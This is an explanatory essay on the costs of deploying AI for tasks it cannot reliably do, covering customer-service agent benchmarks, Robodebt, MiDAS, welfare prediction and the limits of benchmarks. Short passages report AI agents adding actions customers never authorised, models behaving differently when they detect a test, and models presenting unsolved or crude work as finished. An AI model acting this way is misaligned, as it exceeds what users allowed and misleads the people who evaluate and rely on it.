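# The costs and dangers of deploying AI for tasks it cannot do

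## What counts as a task an AI system cannot do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers, write software, drive cars and help officials decide who receives a benefit. They do some of this work well, but organisations also give them tasks they cannot do, or cannot do well enough for anyone to rely on the result. This may only waste a software budget, but it can also lead to a wrongful arrest or a lost entitlement to care. A functionality failure occurs when a deployed system does not do what it was built, bought or advertised to do.

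Whether an AI system can do a task depends on the task, the required standard, the operating conditions and the consequences of an error. The required standard is the quality and error rate the work must meet to be usable, and the consequences of an error determine how strict it has to be. The operating conditions are the range of situations for which the designers built and tested the system. For an organisation's purposes, a system cannot do a task when its results under the conditions it actually meets fall short of the required standard.

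A model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce text, predictions or other output. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are families of such models. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message or changing a database record, towards a goal that a user has set. Reliability is the share of attempts that meet the required standard in real use.

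### The same request at a shop and at a bank

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI agents handle customer service requests, such as a request for a refund. Agents get a written policy and a set of tools, a second language model plays the customer, and the database at the end of each conversation is compared with the correct end state. In June 2024, even leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. Agents completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks when they had to succeed in all eight attempts. By 2026, leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the test's airline, retail and telecoms tasks on the first try, according to *τ-knowledge*, published by Sierra, the company behind the test.

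*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank's help desk, where requests sound much the same but the rules are spread across 698 internal documents. An average task draws on about 19 of these documents and needs between nine and ten tool calls. Some of the tools appear only in the documents, so an agent must find the right page before it can take the right action. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try.

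A manager who had seen only the retail scores could reasonably have expected the bank's agent to work. Real companies add further difficulties. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) describes businesses in which many requirements exist only in the heads of staff and change as the business changes. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which covers 668 support tickets, finds that agents tend to guess where the documents have gaps, when they should ask a question or decline to act.

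The two settings also differ in how serious an error is. A shop can let an agent settle small refunds and accept occasional mistakes, whereas a bank that reverses the wrong transaction may have to compensate the customer and explain the error to its regulator. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service tasks.

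One failed attempt does not show that an AI system cannot do a task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a single item because of ambiguous wording, random variation in its output or a fault in the software that reads its answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability statistically. A model has it if its average performance over many similar requests stays clearly above a baseline and if the result holds when the wording changes slightly. Tests can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier check had found faults in the other 24, and the models' accuracy rose markedly on the remaining tasks.

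### How AI products fail

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known classification of functionality failures in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They worked backwards from failures because they found no satisfactory definition of functionality. They rejected fitness for the intended use because some intended uses are impossible, and agreement with the vendor's specification because a system can meet it without solving the problem. "Meeting expectations" was too broad, since it covers almost every ethical complaint about AI. They selected 283 incidents, dating from 2012 to 2021, from a public repository of over 800. In each, a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and they sorted the incidents by what had gone wrong.

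| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no plausible connection with the thing to predict, or the necessary data do not exist | Software that claims to infer "criminality" from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Developers choose a bad design, build it badly or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty |
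| Failures after deployment | The system meets conditions, attackers or uses that its designers did not plan for | Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Failures of communication | A seller invents, exaggerates or misdescribes what the product does | ScaleFactor, a start-up that sold AI bookkeeping while, according to former employees, accountants did most of it by hand |

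The classes overlap, since vendors often claim that a product works when it cannot. They are useful mainly because they point to different remedies. More testing would have helped in Idaho, but testing software that looks for criminality in faces would only confirm that it should not be sold. The classification has also had some influence on policy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced it and treated product functionality as a risk in its own right.

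Raji and colleagues' broader complaint is that critics of AI tend to ask whether a system is fair before they ask whether it works. They call this the functionality assumption. Much technical research on fairness, for instance, looks for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the unconstrained model would be accurate, or at least useful. Audits of hiring software commonly check that the tool selects protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, but they rarely check whether it picks good employees, so a tool that chose at random could pass. Raji and colleagues argue that society can weigh a product's benefits against its harms only if the product works, because otherwise it has no benefits.

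The argument is persuasive about which question to ask first, but it separates the two questions too sharply. If a facial recognition system performs well on light-skinned men and badly on dark-skinned women, whether it works depends on who is in front of the camera. The four-part definition handles this reasonably well, because the operating conditions of a police system include everyone the police might search for.

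Another part of the argument is out of date. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears about losing control of highly capable AI extremely premature, arguing that a system must work before it can work too well, but they were judging the products of the time. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks from programming to literary scholarship, and judged it close to the level of most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Organisations now have to ask whether a system works and also what it might do if it works very well.

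### Misuse, attack and unwanted goals

Incapacity is one of several causes of harm from AI, and the others call for different responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate kinds of risk, and divides malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. A rough test for incapacity is whether the harm would shrink if the system became better at its task. Harm from misuse would probably grow, because a fraudster who writes deceptive messages with a language model benefits from a better model.

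Careless use is harder to classify. The Las Vegas officers who searched with poor photographs were not trying to defeat the software, but Raji and colleagues count the case as a functionality failure. They argue that designers can foresee such behaviour and build in warnings or limits. That seems right where the behaviour is common, because it is then part of the software's normal operating conditions, as poor photographs would be if half of all searches used them.

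An attack is a deliberate attempt by an outsider to make a system fail. Raji and colleagues class attacks among post-deployment failures, but they are worth treating separately because an organisation can measure the rate of ordinary errors, whereas an attacker who finds a weakness will exploit it again. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude-based agent ran a small shop in the company's office. By the second phase, the agent had become much better at finding goods, setting prices and selling to customers who dealt with it in good faith, but staff who set out to manipulate it could still do so. That may be tolerable in a shop among trusted colleagues. A shop open to the public will certainly meet dishonest customers, so the same weakness also counts as incapacity there.

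A capable system may also pursue something its user did not want. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure this problem, but they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". An observer cannot always easily tell this problem from incapacity. Sierra reports that many models complete a banking request correctly and then add steps the customer never authorised, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. The models may have misread the request, which is incapacity, or training may have inclined them to do more than the user asked. Anthropic suspects that a similar inclination led to many of its AI shopkeeper's bad deals. Training had made the models helpful in the way a friend is helpful, and more knowledge of retail would not have changed that.

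### Three hard cases

**A system that is right 95% of the time** may or may not be able to do a task, depending on how serious its errors are and how many steps the task has. Suppose a shop saves $4 whenever an agent handles a refund correctly and nobody checks the result. At 95%, the shop breaks even if each error costs it $76, or 19 times the saving, and loses money if errors cost more. Aviation has a far stricter standard. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In a ten-step task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will finish without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

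It also matters which cases make up the remaining 5%. Sierra found that GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.2, completed 37.4% of the banking tasks on the first try and 20.6% four times out of four. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been only about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. An organisation can use such an agent if it can tell beforehand which tasks are which. If it can't, the agent's suitability depends on whether a person reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone, because a mistake can delete a company's live database before anyone intervenes.

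**A deployed system may fail at a task its model could do because it lacks the access it needs.** *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's ordinary success rate on a task with its success rate when the experimenter supplies correct results for the earlier steps. A large gap means that the failures come from those earlier steps. Shi and colleagues ran a similar check by giving agents the exact documents each banking task required. The best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, rose to 39.7%. Poor searching therefore accounted for part of the failure, but the agents still got most tasks wrong when they had the right documents.

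Anthropic's AI-run shop lost money in its first phase, and the company thinks a lack of proper tools was a likely cause. It then added customer records, better web search and an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had also switched to newer models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools. A system without the access it needs cannot do the job for the organisation deploying it, even if the same model could do it with that access. It still matters whether the problem is missing access or the model itself, because connecting a database is usually quicker than waiting for a better model.

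**A system that succeeds only in the laboratory** can do the laboratory task, which is a different task from the one in the field. It usually fails in the field because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested it and the cases it meets in use. The difference can be slight. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. A good laboratory result is a reason to run a trial under working conditions, where measured success is often lower.

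### A boundary that moves

Any statement about what AI cannot do needs a date and the name of a model. In spring 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a secondary school contest that requires full proofs. The study eventually covered eleven models. Most scored below 5% and the best scored about 30%, but nearly every answer presented the problem as solved. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 Olympiad, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 29 March 2026).

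AI systems are also getting better at customer service, but more slowly. The best score on the simulated bank's tasks rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 51.3% by the start of December, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. That is fast progress, but still far short of what a bank would need to leave the agent unsupervised. Writing in November, Mollick thought the strongest models' remaining weaknesses were now in taste and judgment rather than simple errors, and he doubted that such a model could yet run a business consistently without help.

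Some tasks remain impossible even for better models because the input lacks the necessary information. A photograph of a face, for example, does not contain the information needed to tell whether the person will commit a crime, however capable the model. The Olympiad problems were different because a sufficiently able mathematician could solve them from the question paper.

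## Public decisions that the available data cannot support

Government files hold years of earnings, addresses, family details and dealings with the state, so officials have relied on them to decide who owes money, who has committed fraud and which families need attention. But sometimes the files do not contain the information needed to make these decisions. An agency that automates them anyway will repeat the same mistake across thousands of people.

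### What rich data can predict about a family

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of how well personal data can predict life outcomes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables about each. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and children between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring.

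The score, R², compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. Salganik and colleagues found that the best scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, with about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average. The winning models did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Many teams did worse than that simple model.

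The researchers are hard to blame for these poor predictions, since teams using very different methods made similar ones. Their predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth. The errors were largest for children with unusually high or low grades and for families that had been evicted or lost a job, which are the cases an agency would most want to find.

To learn why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades the best model had badly missed. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

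E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything the file records about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among people whose files are identical. The second, learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A better model or more training cases reduce only learning error.

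The interviews give examples of the first part. One girl's father died after the last survey that the model could use, her mother became depressed, and she eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 reported 1.75, because for one term he attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games. Another girl had chosen the lowest available answer, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother, but the survey could not record that they physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

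Asking more questions might capture some of this, but the added variables make learning harder. Even if every variable in the challenge had only two values, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low accuracy to be normal for predictions of this kind, except over very short periods or where an outcome's past value predicts its next value well.

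Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that such error is irreducible only with the information someone currently holds, and that nobody can know how much of it future measurements will remove. They are right, and researchers should not declare human lives unpredictable because of one survey. An agency, however, has to decide with the information it has. Their argument is a reason for the agency to collect different information, but not to buy a more powerful model for the same information.

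Two large studies from autumn 2026 support this. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes for the same families. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (R² of about 0.6) and household income (0.53).

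In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model trained on government registers, which cover the whole population, identified 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it picked out had one. A language model and a transformer, a related type of neural network, did no better than older methods, and adding training cases beyond about 100,000 improved predictions only marginally. Models trained on fewer than 1,000 survey cases predicted better, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

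Newer models can still extract more from some data. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. It predicted the next event in a person's life correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. So learning error has not disappeared. But some of these events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as the end of military service follows its start, which makes them easier to predict than an eviction.

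### Robodebt: a yearly total for a fortnightly question

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a simpler task than prediction. It had to establish whether someone had been overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for the year.

The scheme compared that total with the income a person had reported while claiming. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If it received no payslips or other evidence, it divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and told the person to repay the supposed overpayment. It did this for payments as far back as 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips five or more years old.

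Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full amount. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much each fortnight would be entitled to only A$50, so the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and bills her for A$5,850. A man who earned A$26,000 while he was claiming, and hid it, would have the same yearly income.

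| | Woman who claimed correctly | Man who hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earned during the 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Earned during the other 13 fortnights | A$26,000 | A$0 |
| Annual income in the tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| What the person really owes | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| What averaging says the person owes | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

No method that uses only annual totals, including averaging, can distinguish the woman's case from the man's. If half of the people with these records were like the woman and half like the man, a machine learning model trained to minimise squared error would predict a debt of A$3,250 for all of them, which would be wrong in every case. Payslips would immediately show which case applied to each person.

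Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. In Austaxpolicy, the expert who examined the method for the Royal Commission into the scheme points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings, particularly students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. Irregular work is also a common reason to need a benefit for part of a year, so the method was least reliable for the people most likely to be in the files.

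Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that income averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government settled a class action in 2020 with A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

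### MiDAS: fraud without evidence of intent

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system checked for conflicts between workers' and employers' reports, and it could issue a finding of fraud without a person reviewing the case. Claimants in a later federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that MiDAS also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings.

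MiDAS also lacked evidence of intent, which fraud requires. A mismatch between two records does not show whether the claimant lied, the claimant misunderstood a form, the employer made a mistake, or someone entered a figure wrongly. Michigan still charged penalties of four times the sum in dispute, and Government Technology reports that the agency took money from wages and seized tax refunds.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it checked. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. Appeals are a poor sample, since people who know they are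 innocent have more reason to appeal. However, the auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify many of the accused properly, so they could not appeal in time.

In a further review of about 28,000 fraud cases from those years, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had so far reversed 47.5% of the findings and confirmed the rest, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is much lower than the 93%, but it still means that nearly half of the fraud findings in that review were wrong. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

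Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, and many people would not call either of them AI. They belong here because both failed at drawing conclusions about people from records, and a machine learning model would have to do the same thing with the same records. A modern model might have made fewer clerical mistakes in Michigan, but it could not have determined what a claimant intended from a wage record.

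### One error, thousands of people

Officials make mistakes too, but they do not all make the same ones. If one of a hundred caseworkers misunderstands a rule, roughly one case in a hundred is at risk, and a colleague or supervisor may notice that this caseworker's decisions differ from the others. When software misapplies the rule, it makes the same mistake in every case of that kind, and there are no other caseworkers' decisions to compare with its own.

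Appeals do not necessarily stop such decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling removed only one person's debt. According to Government Technology, Michigan's records show that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015.

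Using several models instead of one would not always help either. In the Dutch study, the five best models trained on the registers all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. If five agencies had each bought one of those models, all five would have been wrong about the same people. One advantage of a shared error is that an agency that admits to it can search for everyone affected and repay them together, although by then some of them have been in debt for years.

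### Contracts judged by their first pages

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He had no background in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day. The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI language model, which labelled it "munchable" if it seemed inessential. More than 2,000 contracts got this label, according to ProPublica, which obtained the code.

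The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It listed around 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In one case it extracted none of the required details, labeled the contract as administrative support anyway and marked it for cancellation. ProPublica found that the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

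Some of these failures were easy to avoid. The correct values were in a public database, and newer models could already process documents more than 50 times as long as the extract. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department had under contract. No model could have answered some of the other questions from the contract alone. The tool had to assess whether the department's own staff could take over the work, and more than 500 contracts received the label partly on those grounds. The answer depends on who works at each hospital and what else they have to do, which a contract with an outside supplier does not normally include.

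It is unclear how much damage the tool did. Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and just follow its output, and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The department also described several rounds of review by its experts, although the value of such checks depends on how much time and information the reviewers have. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. Their presence on the list does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, and ProPublica reports that the department's lists were shorter and contained significant errors.

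### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that predictive optimisation is illegitimate by default, whether the system is public or commercial. They define it as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Examples include detaining a defendant who may commit a crime and investigating a family whose child may suffer abuse. Robodebt and MiDAS fall outside the definition because they used fixed rules to judge past conduct, but much of the argument also applies to them.

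It starts from the way developers justify these systems. They do not usually claim that the public has debated and chosen the criteria for a decision. They claim that the system is accurate, fair and cheap. Wang and colleagues try to show that the systems tend to fail by those standards, for seven reasons:

1. A good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date may need a reminder or a lift, and detention is not the only response.
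2. The data rarely measure what the decision-maker cares about. Police records show arrests, for instance, and many crimes never lead to one.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge, because places, policies and behaviour change.
4. Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately, even with good data.
5. Systems perform differently for different groups, and technical adjustments cannot fully repair this.
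6. People find it hard to contest a decision when they cannot see what they would have to disprove.
7. People change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards, often without changing the thing it was meant to predict.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to answer these objections before an agency uses such a system, rather than critics having to prove harm case by case. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) reaches a related position from measurement theory and proposes questions an agency can ask about whether the predictive task is legitimate.

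The Fragile Families work supports the fourth premise most directly. Cantrell and colleagues note, however, that they predicted six years ahead, whereas tools in social services often look only weeks or months ahead and have many more cases to learn from. Such tools could be more accurate, but they could also be less accurate, because administrative records often lack the most useful facts and a live system has to predict a later period than the one it learned from. The premise holds for many outcomes, but an agency has to test whether it holds for its own. The first premise does not depend on accuracy, because even a perfect forecast of who will miss a court date would not settle what the court should do about it.

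### When a weak prediction beats a judge

Most of these objections apply to people too. Judges and social workers predict badly, rely on poor proxies and treat groups differently, and nobody can fully inspect their reasoning. If an agency has to decide either way, a weak prediction may still be better than the human judgement it replaces.

The best evidence for this reply comes from bail decisions in New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if a model made these decisions instead of judges, about 40% fewer people would be held before trial with no increase in crime, and racial disparities would shrink. That would be a large benefit, since each needless detention takes away a person's freedom and possibly their job.

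The comparison is hard because a court learns what defendants do on release only if a judge releases them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by using differences in leniency among judges who receive cases more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to detain until it matched the detention rate of stricter judges, and compared the resulting crime rates. This works only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

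The reply also holds only if the decision depends mostly on the prediction. Bail fits this condition fairly well, because the law directs judges to focus on what a defendant will do if released, but even there a judge may care about things the model leaves out, such as the seriousness of a possible crime. In child protection, an official also has to judge whether stepping in would help. The reply also requires that the person who would otherwise decide has much the same information as the model. It fails this condition for Robodebt, because an official who asked for payslips would have had information that the formula lacked.

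The consequences of an error also matter, so a prediction can be good enough to decide who is offered help but far too weak to support an accusation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 families will face eviction in the coming year, and an agency can send a housing adviser to 100. Choosing at random would reach about 10 of the families at risk. A weak model that reached 20 would double the value of the programme, and the other 80 families would only have had an unnecessary visit. If the agency used the same list to stop a benefit, 80 of the 100 families would lose it because of a wrong prediction.

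Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation for possible fraud or error, and tested it against caseworkers before relying on it. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes unusually careful preparation, including outside advice and repeated tests for bias. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It also led to more investigations but was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one, and the city dropped it.

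## Why test scores overstate what a system can do on the job

Amsterdam learned that Smart Check was no better than its caseworkers because the city tried it on real applications first. Many organisations choose a system on weaker evidence, such as its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, which developers use to compare models. The best models now get close to full marks on many benchmarks. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model of that name scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. When the research group Epoch AI gave the same model some of its staff's work in October 2026, the results met only 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees.

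### What benchmarks leave out

People who build benchmarks need tasks they can grade cheaply and in large numbers, so they favour questions with a definite answer and programs that a computer can run and check. That leaves out much of what an employer cares about. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), from the data company Snorkel, compares four models on programming tasks. GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks, 56.8%, when the grading ignored the quality of the design, but the fewest, 15.9%, when design counted. Claude Fable 5 fell from 46.5% to 29.1%, which was the highest score when design counted. Judging design is partly a matter of opinion, as is a senior engineer's decision to accept a colleague's code. Code that runs but needs rework may not save a developer any time.

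Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI companies sometimes train their models towards a particular test, much as a school drills its pupils for an exam. Benchmark builders often set a test's difficulty according to what earlier models could do, without measuring how well people do the same work. A score of 90% may then show only that the test has become too easy for newer models.

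Most benchmark tasks come with everything needed to solve them, whereas the businesses in *τ^τ-Bench* leave many requirements unwritten. Benchmark tasks also tend to be short, while an employee's project may take days. Scoring a model on single attempts can also overstate its reliability. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts a business task as reliably solved only if the model succeeds in all five attempts. Fable 5 did so on 57.8% of tasks, the best result of 28 models. If Toloka had counted single attempts, it could have scored anywhere from 58% to about 92%, depending on how often it succeeded on the remaining tasks.

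### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real work. The researchers bought samples of past jobs from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some from elsewhere. After filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the job, and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Together they took over 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000.

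An AI agent receives the brief and files for a project. People then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

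Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators vote on each project and agree 94.4% of the time. But almost every project fails, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline cases.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, often amateurish or childlike in appearance, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Technical faults such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6%, and in 14.8% the parts did not match, as when a house changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. Agents did best at sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports and finding data.

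Scores had risen sharply by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The first figure published for Fable 5 was 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that this figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22.

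Even with a 15.8% success rate, Fable 5 failed about five projects in six. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The center published three examples of Fable 5's work, including the ring, and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

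The index still leaves out some of the harder parts of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client and made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job. Only ten projects are public. Keeping the rest private prevents developers from training on them but limits what outsiders can check. In Epoch AI's benchmark directory, the *Remote Labor Index* page carries the label "Not enough info".

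### When one model judges another

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This agent opened the AI's work and the professional's in the proper software, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators, then tested it on two models they had not used for this adjustment.

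| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the judge's strictness | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated success by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects and at least 55% of the Opus 4.8 projects that it accepted.

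The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the difficulty of judging, which requires an agent to operate professional software, one of the things agents still do worst. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, but a judge could discover this only by opening the model. OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem with GDPval, its test of professional tasks. The automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

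The automated judge ranked the models nearly correctly, so a developer can use it to see whether a new version has improved. But an organisation that wants to know how much of the output it can send to customers needs the absolute figure, and it has to pay people to check the output to get it.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each one right with probability p, that errors are independent and that any error ruins the result. The chance of success is then

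P = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that seems excellent in a short demonstration can be useless for a long job. To finish a 20-step task nine times out of ten, it has to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

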